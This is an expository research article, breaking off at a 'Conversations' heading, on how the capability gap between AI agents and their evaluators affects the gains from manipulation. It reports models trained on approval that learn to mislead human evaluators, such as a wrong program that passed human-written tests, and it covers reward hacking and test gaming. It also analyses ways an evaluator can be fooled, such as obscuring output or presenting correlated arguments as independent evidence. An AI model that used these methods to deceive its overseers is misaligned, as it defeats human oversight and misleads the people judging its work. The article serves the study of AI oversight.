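# How the ability gap between an AI agent and its evaluator affects the payoff from persuasion

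## The question and how to measure it

Developers train many AI systems on approval. A person, or a second model in a person's place, judges the system's output, and training makes outputs like the approved ones more common. This works as long as the judge can tell good work from bad. But a system can also win approval by making poor work look good, and one might expect this to become easier as AI systems become more able than their judges. Whether it accounts for a growing share of the approval depends a good deal on what one counts, and there are at least three things one could count.

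*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a small programming problem that shows both routes. The program must read a list of numbers, each of them 1 or −1, and then answer queries about whether the whole list could be rearranged so that a given stretch adds up to zero. It only has to check that the stretch has an even length and that the list contains enough 1s to fill half of it and enough −1s to fill the other half. A language model missed this and wrote a wrong program, and the people judging it easily found the mistake in a small helper function. After further training on a reward designed to resemble human verdicts, the same model wrote a different wrong program, with nested loops and no helper function. The people judging that one had trouble following it, so they wrote their own tests, all of which it passed. But on the full set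 of tests that came with the problem, it passed only 26.8%, compared with 58.3% for the first program.

### Agents, evaluators and approval

An agent here is an AI system that produces an output, and the evaluator is the person or model that judges that output. Approval is a favourable verdict from the evaluator, such as a yes, a high rating or a numerical reward. The capability gap is the difference between the agent's and the evaluator's ability at the task. Researchers measure it by test scores, the amount of computation used in training, or Elo ratings, which are calculated from pairwise contests so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

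The best-known way to train for approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first collect human verdicts on a set of outputs. Because it is impractical to ask a person about every output produced in training, they fit a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would say. Then they adjust the agent so that its outputs score well with the reward model. RLHF is part of post-training, which is all the training after a model's initial training on text.

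Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards in this procedure that are easy to confuse. The first is the true quality of the output, which experts could establish with unlimited time. The second is an ordinary evaluator's verdict after a few minutes. The third is an automatic prediction of that verdict, and only this one is used in training. In the programming experiment, the researchers lacked the data to fit a reward model, so they used a cruder stand-in that rewarded the agent for passing the two simplest of the benchmark's tests. An agent can learn to exploit such a stand-in without fooling anyone, since people reject output that is plainly bad. The case above is instructive because the trick also worked on tests that people wrote and that the agent had not seen in training.

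### Why a short-sighted agent can still manipulate

An agent can have a use for manipulation even if it has no stake in the future. A myopic agent optimizes only the reward of the current episode (one complete attempt at a task). Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied a stricter form of myopia at Google DeepMind. An ordinary reinforcement learner in situation *s* chooses the action *a* that maximizes *r*(*s*, *a*) plus the rewards it can expect afterwards. Their agent maximizes only *r*(*s*, *a*), so its horizon is a single step. Any foresight has to come from the evaluator, whose approval of each step includes a guess at how useful that step will turn out to be.

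Training a learner to ignore later steps removes its incentive to use strategies that are rewarded only over several steps. In one experiment, an agent first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. The ordinary learner learns to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. Simple tests help only in the second step, so a learner that ignores that step has no reason to write them. It also has no reason to change a person's habits gradually for the sake of later reward. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, observe that a recommender system cannot addict a user in a single step, though it might do so over many.

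But the wrong program with the nested loops involved only one step. The agent submitted one output and received one verdict, and whatever made the output hard to see through was already in it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that their agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the current approval, for instance by making the evaluator think that an action will turn out well when it will not. Their method does nothing against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe, because each sycophantic reply is rewarded immediately. They add that letting the agent argue for its action before the evaluator decides can make the problem worse, even though such arguments may be just what an evaluator needs when the task is hard.

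### Persuasion, manipulation and honest error

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any communication that raises the chance of a favourable verdict or changes a belief, whether through a clear proof or a made-up statistic. Manipulation is persuasion that wins approval by misleading the evaluator about the quality or truth of the output. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion that subverts a person's reasoning, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence stands up to the person's scrutiny. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and how to separate it from legitimate influence.

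Much of the disagreement is about what else the definition should include. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing proposals by four criteria: whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. A definition based on misleading the evaluator requires a kind of covertness, since an evaluator who can see that a statistic is invented will not be misled by it. It leaves out intent, mainly for practical reasons, because nobody has a settled method for finding out what a language model intends, and training can favour misleading outputs without any plan behind them.

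Leaving intent out makes it harder to say what counts as an honest error. Suppose an agent makes its best attempt at a problem and shows its working, but gets the answer wrong, and the evaluator approves it without noticing the mistake. The output is wrong, but nothing in it is there because it misleads. Carroll and colleagues draw a related distinction between a system that behaves manipulatively by chance and one whose behaviour is part of a systematic pattern that serves some outcome. A single output is rarely enough to tell which it was. For example, nested loops in an agent's code may have survived training because reviewers can't follow them, or they may just be bad code.

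Changing the evaluator and seeing how the agent's outputs change would settle whether training shapes the agent's errors to fit the evaluator. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system adapts its behaviour to keep up its influence on a person, the behaviour looks like the result of planning. The same test works without assuming planning. One can train the agent against evaluators who write harder tests. If its programs start to pass those tests but are still wrong, then training is shaping the errors to fit the evaluator, because ordinary mistakes would not tend to start passing harder tests.

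### How much of the approval goes to wrong answers

Let *c* be the chance that the agent's answer is correct. Let *t* be the rate at which the evaluator accepts correct answers and *f* the rate at which the evaluator accepts wrong ones. The last of these is the false acceptance rate, which many papers call the false positive rate. The agent then wins approval at the rate

*ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*

and the share of approval from wrong answers is

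(1 − *c*)*f* / (*ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*).

Some invented numbers show how these behave. In all three cases the evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers.

| Case | *c* | *f* | Approval rate | Share from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 0.5 | 0.3 | 60% | 25% |
| Strong agent, same tasks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 89% | 9% |
| Strong agent, harder tasks | 0.5 | 0.8 | 85% | 47% |

The weak agent answers half the tasks correctly, which gives it 45 points of approval. The evaluator also accepts 30% of its wrong answers, which adds 15 points, so wrong answers account for 25% of its approval. The evaluator accepts 80% of the strong agent's wrong answers, but the strong agent is rarely wrong on the same tasks, so the share falls to 9%. On tasks as hard for the strong agent as the original ones were for the weak agent, the share rises to 47%.

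A wider capability gap thus tends to raise both *c* and *f*, and they pull the share in opposite directions. To see which wins, it helps to look at the odds that an approved answer is wrong, which are

((1 − *c*) / *c*) × (*f* / *t*).

With *t* fixed, the share rises only if *f* grows by a larger factor than the odds of a correct answer, *c*/(1 − *c*). From the first case to the second, *f* grew by a factor of about 2.7 and the odds by a factor of 9, so the share fell. At the strong agent's *f*, its share would equal the weak agent's 25% if *c* were about 0.73. Since *f* cannot exceed 1, an agent that gets more than about 77% of the tasks right will have a smaller share than the weak agent, however convincing its mistakes are.

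The table also shows how much the evaluator reduces the share of wrong answers. Half of the weak agent's answers are wrong, but only a quarter of the approved ones are, so the evaluator is doing some useful filtering. With the strong agent, the evaluator lowers the share only slightly, from 10% to 9% in the second case and from 50% to 47% in the third. The share of approved answers that are wrong is low in the second case only because the tasks were easy. If *t* and *f* were equal, that share would be 1 − *c*, and approval would carry no information.

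The share therefore always depends partly on which tasks people set. An experiment that holds the tasks fixed while the agent improves will tend to show a falling share. That result may be a poor guide to real-world use because, as Wen and colleagues remark, people use language models for more complex tasks as the models become more capable. A developer who watched only the approval rate would have trouble noticing the difference, because 89% and 85% are so close.

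### What an agent stands to gain

The gain from manipulation is the most approval the agent can get with any output, minus the most it can get with an honest one. It measures how much the agent could gain by misleading the evaluator, which neither *f* nor the share measures. An honest output does not have to be correct. It can be a sincere attempt that states the agent's doubts, or an admission that the agent could not do the task.

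An agent that can solve a task has little to gain from manipulation. If the evaluator accepts its correct answer 90% of the time, any other output can raise approval by at most 10 percentage points. The agent might get some of that increase by inventing a source for a true claim that the evaluator would otherwise have doubted. This is manipulation by the definition above, but it never appears in *f* or in the share, because the answer is correct. In general, the gain cannot exceed 1 minus the best honest approval, and this limit falls as the agent gets better at the task.

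If the agent cannot solve a task but the evaluator can check the answer, the evaluator will reject both a sincere failed attempt and a misleading one, so the gain is again close to zero. Now suppose the evaluator cannot check the answer either, and would approve 30% of sincere attempts that admit doubts and 80% of confident answers with fabricated support. The gain is then 50 percentage points. A gain that large requires both conditions, because the agent's inability to solve the task keeps approval of sincere attempts low, and the evaluator's inability to check the answer lets the misleading one through.

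Greater ability can therefore reduce the gain from persuasion on tasks the agent becomes able to solve and increase it on tasks it still can't solve, where a more able agent can write a more convincing wrong answer. Manipulation may benefit the agent only once the ability gap passes some threshold, but this is a conjecture that needs a model of how the evaluator checks answers.

The gain measures an agent's incentive to manipulate its evaluator, but the agent may never act on even a large incentive. Carroll and colleagues list possible reasons, including limited data, too little training and a training process that settles on another strategy. A high false acceptance rate also does not necessarily mean that an agent gained from manipulation, because its honest mistakes may be hard to spot.

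### Why the change in false acceptance is the better measure

That last possibility is why *f* shouldn't be read as a rate of manipulation. In the example with the fabricated support, the evaluator accepts 80% of the misleading answers but would have accepted 30% of the sincere failures. Reporting the full 80% as the effect of manipulation therefore includes the evaluator's ordinary oversights, which can be common. In the programming trial by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted about 30% of the wrong programs that the model wrote before any RLHF.

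A better measure is how much approval training changes *f*. This means giving the same agent the same tasks before and after the training and comparing how often the evaluator accepts its wrong answers. The evaluator's ordinary oversights affect both measurements, so they largely cancel.

They cancel only if the wrong answers are comparable. For example, an evaluator might accept 20% of wrong answers on 50 easy-to-check tasks and 60% on 50 hard-to-check ones. Before training, the agent fails 40 of each, so *f* is 40%. Training then teaches it to solve 30 more of the easy tasks and changes nothing else. It now fails 10 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and *f* rises to 52%. The agent is no more misleading than before, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes are on tasks where the evaluator is less likely to catch them.

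Wen and colleagues avoid this by computing the false acceptance rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Their *f* therefore differs from the one in the formula for the share, which is the rate over all the wrong answers an agent gives. They also trained models on true correctness instead of approval, and found that those models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that any further training makes a model's mistakes harder to see.

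The measure may miss some manipulation, since a model can pick up misleading habits from the human writing in its initial training, as Carroll and colleagues note, and those habits are already in the baseline. It may also pick up a more innocent effect if approval training makes every answer more fluent and evaluators become readier to accept all of them, right and wrong. In that case *t* would rise along with *f*, so a rise in *f* alone is much stronger evidence of manipulation.

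### Where the worry comes from

The worry is older than these experiments. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, proposed "approval-directed agents", which estimate how highly a human evaluator would rate each possible action if they considered it at length, then take the action with the highest estimate. He offered this as a safer alternative to agents that pursue their own goals. Part of the appeal was that the agent would do only what looked good to both itself and the evaluator, so the less able of the two would limit how good its decisions could be.

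Christiano also saw that an evaluator may rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find and take those actions. He thought the best hope was an evaluator who is smarter than the agent and can partly see how it thinks. The worry has since become standard. Farquhar et al. and Wen et al. both cite a 2019 essay by Christiano when they warn that AI systems trained on human judgement may come to look better than they are.

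The problem of equipping such an evaluator is called informed oversight. Arbital's online reference entry *Informed oversight* states the problem for what should be the easiest case, where the evaluator is more able than the agent. The agent produces an output *y*, whose true value is *U*(*y*), and receives a reward *B*(*y*) from the evaluator. If the agent knows nothing that would let it predict where *B* differs from *U*, then from its point of view, pursuing the reward is the same as doing good work. But the agent may have had thoughts while producing *y* that the evaluator never had.

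In one of the entry's examples, the agent must submit part of a sudoku grid that belongs to some full solution. It solves the puzzle and submits a few of the squares. The evaluator is better at sudoku and can produce its own solutions, but most of them will not match the submitted squares, so it cannot tell whether those squares belong to a full solution. A capability gap measured by test scores would favour the evaluator, even though it cannot check the agent's work.

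A comment on the Arbital entry gives a remedy for that example. The agent can justify its answer by showing the rest of the grid, and it is easy to design a reward that makes it do so. The entry also has a harder example, in which the evaluator wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages but cannot detect them. Someone who knew of a message could prove it was there, but there is no short proof that a picture has none. An honest agent therefore could not show that its picture was clean, and the evaluator would have to give every picture the same score.

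## What formal models predict as the gap widens

An employer who sees only part of an employee's work has much the same problem as the evaluator who cannot tell whether a picture hides a message. Economists modelled the employer's problem long before anyone trained language models on approval, and much of the formal work on AI agents and evaluators starts from their models.

### Effort goes where the evaluator looks

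In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a principal who wants several things from an agent but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Standardized tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Because teachers have limited time, rewarding them for test scores leads them to spend less of it on what the tests don't measure.

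In one of their examples, a contractor remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without any such care is worth nothing to the owner. How burdensome the contractor finds the work depends only on his total hours, and he will work some hours without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the owner can measure punctuality perfectly. Any such bonus would make an hour spent on punctuality pay better than an hour spent on care, so the contractor would stop taking care altogether.

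Teaching to the test is not manipulation as defined above, because the scores accurately record how the pupils do on the test. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Those scores misled whoever read them. A model of approval-trained agents has to cover both neglecting what the evaluator does not check and spending effort to make the checks less reliable.

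Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI systems. They derive their main result from four axioms. First, an output has *N* separate qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, where *N* is at least two. Second, the evaluation covers only *K* of them, where *K* is smaller than *N*. Third, the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation, since otherwise training on it would achieve nothing. Fourth, the agent has a finite budget *B* of effort to divide among the qualities, and *B* also measures the agent's capability.

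A further assumption concerns what the agent maximizes. Let *w* be the true worth of a quality to the developer, and let λ, a number between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the agent. An unevaluated quality counts for (1 − λ)*w* in the agent's choices, and an evaluated one counts for (1 − λ)*w* + λ*r*, where *r* is the weight the evaluation gives it. Effort on any quality has diminishing returns.

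The agent gives each unevaluated quality less weight, relative to its true worth, than it gives any evaluated quality. Because the budget is fixed, the agent puts less effort into the unevaluated qualities than the developer would want, and the work is worth less than it could have been. Wang and Huang give a full proof of this main result, which holds for every training method that leaves λ above zero.

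But the result does not establish a trend. Suppose there are two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only one of them, with *w* = *r* = 1 and λ = 0.5. The developer would want an even split of effort, but at every budget the agent puts 80% into the evaluated quality and 20% into the other. Greater capability therefore does not make the neglect any worse in this example, and an agent with a hundred times the budget makes both qualities ten times better.

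Wang and Huang do predict a trend, but it concerns the number of tools an agent can use. They assume, as a fifth axiom, that pairs of tools interact, so the number of qualities worth checking grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. They conclude that distortion grows without bound, but this assumes that distortion always rises as coverage falls, which their main result does not establish. In the square-root example, distortion eventually falls as coverage does. With 100 qualities of equal worth and one of them evaluated, the developer loses about 0.5% of the attainable value to misallocated effort, compared with 5% when there were two qualities. The evaluated quality still receives too much effort, but this takes only a little from each of the other 99.

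### A conjectured threshold for manipulation

All of these results take the evaluation as fixed. Wang and Huang also consider an agent that can spend *m* of its budget *B* on making its output harder to judge. This reduces the number of qualities that the evaluation effectively covers and leaves *B* − *m* for real work. They conjecture that the agent spends on degrading the evaluation only above a critical capability *B*\*.

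The conjecture assumes that effective coverage does not rise with the agent's capability. Wang and Huang reason that more able agents produce longer and more intricate outputs, and an evaluation of fixed size captures less of them. This is plausible for a reviewer reading a very long program. However, a more able agent can make its work easier to check, as a sudoku solver does by showing the whole grid. Wang and Huang call the assumption plausible but not undeniable.

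They argue for the threshold by comparing the value of one more unit of effort put into real work with that of one put into manipulation. At a small budget, the first units of real work are worth more than any manipulation. At a large budget, further work is worth less because of diminishing returns, while the payoff from degrading the evaluation has, they assume, grown with *B*. The two values must therefore be equal at some budget in between.

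This shows that the values cross at least once, but a single threshold requires that they cross only once. If they crossed more than once, an agent might start manipulating at one level of capability and stop at a higher one. To rule this out, Wang and Huang would need to show that the net benefit of manipulation keeps rising with *B*. They leave this step open because it depends on the forms of the agent's objective and of the returns to manipulation.

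They also conjecture a "capability trap", a range just above *B*\* in which a more able agent leaves the developer worse off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a similar formal result for agents that maximize an imperfect proxy for the true reward. Such agents can improve on the status quo if their capability is limited enough, but a sufficiently capable one causes catastrophe unless specifying the proxy took an astronomical amount of information. However, that result is about pursuing the wrong target, which an agent can do without misleading anyone.

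### Which returns diminish faster

Even if someone proved the threshold conjecture, it would establish only when manipulation starts, not how much of the approval manipulation then supplies. A small example shows why.

Let an agent divide its budget *B* between real work *e* and manipulation *m*, and let its approval be

√*e* + 0.1*m*.

One more unit of work adds 1/(2√*e*) to approval, and one more unit of manipulation always adds 0.1. These are equal at *e* = 25, so the agent puts the first 25 units of its budget *B* into work and every further unit into manipulation. At *B* = 100, 25 units of work earn 5 points of approval and 75 units of manipulation earn 7.5, which is 60% of the total. As the budget grows, manipulation's share of approval approaches 100%, while the amount of work stays at 25.

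Now let manipulation have logarithmic returns, so that approval is

√*e* + ln(1 + *m*).

The agent again divides its effort so that one more unit adds the same approval in either use, which gives √*e* = √(*B* + 2) − 1. The table compares the two cases. The gain is the agent's approval minus the √*B* it would get by spending the whole budget on work.

| Budget *B* | Share from manipulation, linear returns | Gain, linear returns | Share from manipulation, logarithmic returns | Gain, logarithmic returns |
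|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 39% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 60% | 2.5 | 24% | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 902.5 | 5% | 4.3 |

The logarithmic case also has a threshold, at *B* = 0.25. Manipulation's share of approval rises from there to a peak of about 42% near *B* = 3.6, then falls continuously as *B* increases further. So manipulation can have a threshold like the one Wang and Huang conjecture and still become a negligible source of approval.

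With logarithmic returns, the agent's incentive to manipulate grows even as the share it spends on manipulation falls. It spends about 4 units on manipulation at *B* = 10 and about 197 at *B* = 10,000, and its gain over honest work rises from 0.9 to 4.3. The share falls only because real work yields so much more.

The prediction therefore depends on whether the returns to manipulation diminish faster than the returns to real work, which the axioms do not determine. Trials on people have found diminishing returns to model size in persuasion, which looks more like the logarithmic case, but real work has diminishing returns too, so this finding alone does not show which returns diminish faster.

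Both formulas also let approval grow without limit, but an evaluator can do no more than approve every output. If approval in the linear case cannot exceed 10, the gain from manipulation rises until *B* = 75. At that budget, 25 units of work and 50 of manipulation bring approval to exactly 10, while honest work alone would bring it to about 8.7. The gain shrinks with larger budgets and reaches zero at *B* = 100, where honest work alone also brings approval to 10.

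Even when the gain is zero, an agent with any reason to save effort would still get half of its approval from manipulation, because reaching the ceiling takes 100 units of work by the honest route and only 75 by the mixed route. If people give more able agents harder tasks, on which each unit of work earns less approval, honest work may no longer reach the ceiling.

### What a rational evaluator can lose

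The two-activity example doesn't explain why manipulation works on the evaluator. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how far anyone can persuade an evaluator who is fully rational and knows what the persuader is doing.

In their main example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He chooses how to investigate, the judge sees his choice, and he must report the result truthfully. If the investigation reveals everything, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, which is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants. The judge knows this, so she puts each incriminated defendant's chance of guilt at one half and convicts all 60.

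No investigation can do better than 60 convictions, because only 30 people are guilty and at least half of those a rational judge convicts must be guilty.

The same reasoning applies to an agent and its evaluator. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is correct, and suppose that the evaluator knows *p* and approves any answer that is at least 50% likely to be correct. At least half of the approved answers must then be correct, so the agent can win approval for at most a proportion 2*p* of its answers, and of course for no more than all of them. The limit is min(2*p*, 1). If the agent always disclosed which answers were wrong, the evaluator would approve a proportion *p*. The most the agent can gain over full disclosure is therefore

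min(2*p*, 1) − *p*.

| Chance the answer is correct (*p*) | Highest approval rate | False acceptance rate | Share of approval from wrong answers | Gain over full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 11% | 50% | 10 points |
| 0.3 | 60% | 43% | 50% | 30 points |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30 points |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10 points |

As the agent becomes more reliable, the false acceptance rate rises to 100% and stays there, while the share of approvals that go to wrong answers holds at one half and then falls. The gain from persuasion peaks when the agent is right half the time (*p* = 0.5), then shrinks because the agent has fewer wrong answers to hide. An agent that is right 90% of the time has no more to gain than one that is right 10% of the time, so judging the trend by the false acceptance rate alone would be misleading, because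 it makes the more reliable agent look like the worst case.

When *p* is above 0.5, the evaluator approves by default, so the agent only has to keep quiet about which answers are wrong. Kamenica and Gentzkow measure the sender's gain against giving no information, and by that measure the gain above 0.5 is zero. The gain is also zero against an honest agent that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because that agent has nothing to disclose and wins approval every time.

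A stricter evaluator loses less. If the evaluator approves only answers that are at least 90% likely to be correct, the limit becomes min(*p*/0.9, 1), and the gain never exceeds 10 points.

These formulas contain no term for the agent's skill at persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can commit in advance to a way of generating evidence and cannot distort the result. They also prove that a sender gains at least as much under this assumption as in any other form of communication with a rational receiver, even one in which the sender can say anything. So a wider capability gap can increase the gain from persuading a rational evaluator only by changing *p*.

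However, the evaluator may gain nothing from the exchange. If the judge acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 defendants in 100. With the prosecutor's evidence, she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent people, so she is still right about 70. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend this to an AI adviser and a person who must answer several yes-or-no questions. The person wants to be right, and the adviser wants as many "yes" answers as possible. They prove that if the questions are independent, the adviser's best strategy leaves the person exactly as accurate as they would be without an adviser. If the questions are related, that strategy can reveal useful information, but it never raises the expected number of correct answers by more than half.

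### Evaluators who misread evidence

Real evaluators rarely meet the conditions for this bound. They would have to know how reliable the agent is, know how it selects what to show them, and draw exactly the right conclusion from what they see.

The bound fails if the evaluator misjudges reliability. An evaluator who thinks *p* is 0.5 when it is 0.3 will approve every answer by default, and 70% of those approvals will be wrong. Not knowing how the agent selects evidence is just as damaging. If the judge believed that the investigation never incriminated the innocent, the prosecutor could run one that incriminated everybody and win every case.

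An evaluator's errors in reasoning can help or hurt the agent. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) models a receiver who gives evidence too little weight, as people sometimes do with advice from algorithms. This receiver moves only a fraction α of the way from a prior *p* to the belief the evidence justifies. To bring the receiver to 0.5, the evidence must therefore justify a belief of *p* + (0.5 − *p*)/α. With *p* = 0.3 and α = 0.5, that is 0.7, and the agent's highest possible approval rate falls from 60% to 43%. If α is below about 0.29, no evidence can bring the receiver to 0.5. This prevents manipulation, but it also prevents an honest agent with conclusive proof from winning approval.

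A sender can persuade an evaluator more often when the evaluator counts the same evidence more than once. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin study an evaluator who treats every signal as independent when the sender has coordinated them. In one example, two states of the world are equally likely, and the sender wants the evaluator to be at least two-thirds confident of the wrong one. The sender can manage this a third of the time with one signal, half the time with three, and two-thirds of the time with ten. The rate approaches 100% as the number of signals grows.

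In the case with three signals, each signal points to the truth two-thirds of the time, and the receiver knows that. But the sender arranges them so that half the time all three point to the truth, and the other half only one does. When only one does, the receiver, who assumes the signals are independent, becomes two-thirds confident of a falsehood. If they were independent, a majority would point the wrong way only about 26% of the time. A receiver who knew about the arrangement would never be fooled, because whenever the signals disagree, the one in the minority is correct.

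This gives a more capable agent a way around the rational limit. An agent that can produce ten seemingly independent arguments from one weak source is in a similar position to the sender, and an evaluator who cannot trace them to that source may count each one as separate evidence. Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case, though. It assumes that the receiver notices no correlation at all and that the sender has complete control over how the signals are correlated.

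### Errors chosen to pass

A measured false acceptance rate can also mislead if the agent's errors change. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) derives the previous section's odds formula and uses it to show that a few independent checks in a row can make unreliable work very reliable. But the proof assumes that, among answers that are equally right or wrong, the evaluator's mistakes don't depend on how the answer was produced.

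An agent that looks for errors the evaluator will pass breaks this assumption. Suppose an evaluator accepts 5% of an agent's ordinary wrong answers. If the agent can predict the verdicts, and each wrong draft has an independent 5% chance of passing, then an agent with 10 wrong drafts has a 40% chance of finding one that will pass. With 100 drafts, the chance is over 99%, so the false acceptance rate rises from 5% to nearly 100% even though the evaluator is no worse than before. Training on approval can have the same effect even if the agent predicts nothing, because training tries many outputs and reinforces the ones that pass.

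The worst-case false acceptance rate is the highest chance that the evaluator approves a wrong answer, across all wrong answers and agent strategies. Computer scientists call it the soundness error of an interactive proof, a procedure in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness this way, with no limit on the prover's computing power.

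For some tasks, an agent has little chance of getting a false claim accepted, however able it is. One example is the claim that two networks have different structures. The evaluator secretly picks one of the two, shuffles the labels on its nodes and asks the agent which network it came from. A sufficiently able agent can always tell if the structures differ, but if they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue and even an all-powerful agent is right only half the time. An agent making the false claim has about one chance in a million of answering 20 rounds correctly. In cases like this, the assumption behind Wang and Huang's conjecture does no harm, because the protection against false claims doesn't weaken as the agent improves.

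Greater ability then mostly helps the honest agent. Shu and colleagues gave AI agents 100 tasks that each required proving a true claim to a checking program. Even in the worst case, the programs had at most about a one in eight million chance of accepting a false claim. On average, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded on 41 of the tasks and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on 62.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) model a human evaluator who, unlike a checking program, sometimes carries out a check wrongly. The person rejects a claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed. They prove that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level whatever the agent does. However, each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the person carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, a true claim backed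 by an agent that always answers well is guaranteed only about an 82% chance of passing 20 checks.

The guarantee also depends on a known limit on how often a single check can pass a false claim. Choosing what to check at random can provide that limit, as can an exact tool such as a proof assistant. Checks on many things people ask language models for, such as a business plan or a literature review, have no such limit. Having a model do the checking instead of a person does not provide one either. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a model verifier may miss flaws in an argument when the subject is near the edge of its competence, and the formal guarantees then no longer hold.

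Experiments can more easily show that the worst case is bad than that it is good. Zhang and colleagues ran two stress tests in which they told one model to defend wrong answers and a second model to challenge it, and the second model rejected most of the defences. But each test used only one way of arguing for a wrong answer, and another might have worked better. The false acceptance rate in such a test therefore estimates a lower bound on the worst case. Only experiments, including those that model oversight as a contest between players with Elo ratings, can measure how close real agents come to the worst case as they become more capable than their evaluators.

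## Trials of how model size affects persuasion of people

The largest experiments on how quickly the returns to persuasion diminish are about politics. Language models of different sizes argue for one side of a policy question, and researchers then ask people how far they agree. These trials show whether larger models shift people's opinions more, and what the models do to shift them. They do not give a false acceptance rate, because agreeing with a policy is not the same as judging an answer correct.

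### Single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 language models each write three persuasive messages of about 200 words on each of 10 US policy issues, such as border restrictions and the electoral college, for 720 messages in total. They then surveyed 25,982 US adults, some of whom had just read one of the messages. They measured a message's effect as the difference in average agreement with its position between people who had read it and people who had read nothing.

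Twenty-two of the models were open, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers gave these models the same extra training in following instructions, so that differences between them would mostly reflect size. The other two were commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Their developers keep the sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

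A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of parameters. If one model is *k* times as large as another, the expected difference in their persuasive effects is therefore

1.26 × ln(*k*)

percentage points. Doubling the size adds about 0.9 points and multiplying it by ten adds about 2.9, whatever the starting point. Going from 10 billion parameters to 100 billion adds no more than going from 1 billion to 10 billion, though it takes ten times as many new parameters. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has only 7 billion parameters, and no model did significantly better than messages written by people.

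On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in model size adds the same amount of persuasion, so the curve flattens but never stops rising. The idea that persuasion may soon stop rising comes from a log-logistic curve, which Hackenburg and colleagues fitted to the same data in an exploratory analysis. This curve levels off, and it implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, while the logarithmic curve implies a difference of 5.8 points. The log-logistic curve fits the data better, but on some measures only slightly. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 with the log-logistic curve and 1.47 with the logarithmic one.

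Larger models may have done better only because small ones often failed at the task. The researchers gave each message one point for readable English, one for being about the assigned issue and one for arguing on the assigned side. Models that averaged two points or fewer had no persuasive effect, while both commercial models scored all three points. When the researchers adjusted for this score, the association between model size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Message length, readability, and emotional or moral language did not predict persuasion.

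On this reading, size helps until a model can reliably write a coherent page arguing its assigned side, and very little after that. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), an early version of the paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues wrote that coherence appeared to account for the larger models' advantage. In the published version, they call it only a potential explanation. That caution is sensible because they did not plan this analysis in advance, and a three-point checklist can't measure the difference between a passable argument and an excellent one.

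After allowing for issue and model size, persuasiveness also varied much more between messages (a standard deviation of 3.42 points) than between models (0.98 points). A developer who could perfectly predict how persuasive each draft would be could pick the best of 12. If drafts vary normally with the standard deviation found between messages, that draft would beat an average one by about 5.6 points, almost as much as the logarithmic curve predicts for a model 100 times larger. Nobody can predict people's reactions perfectly, but a developer can train a reward model to estimate them.

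### Conversations

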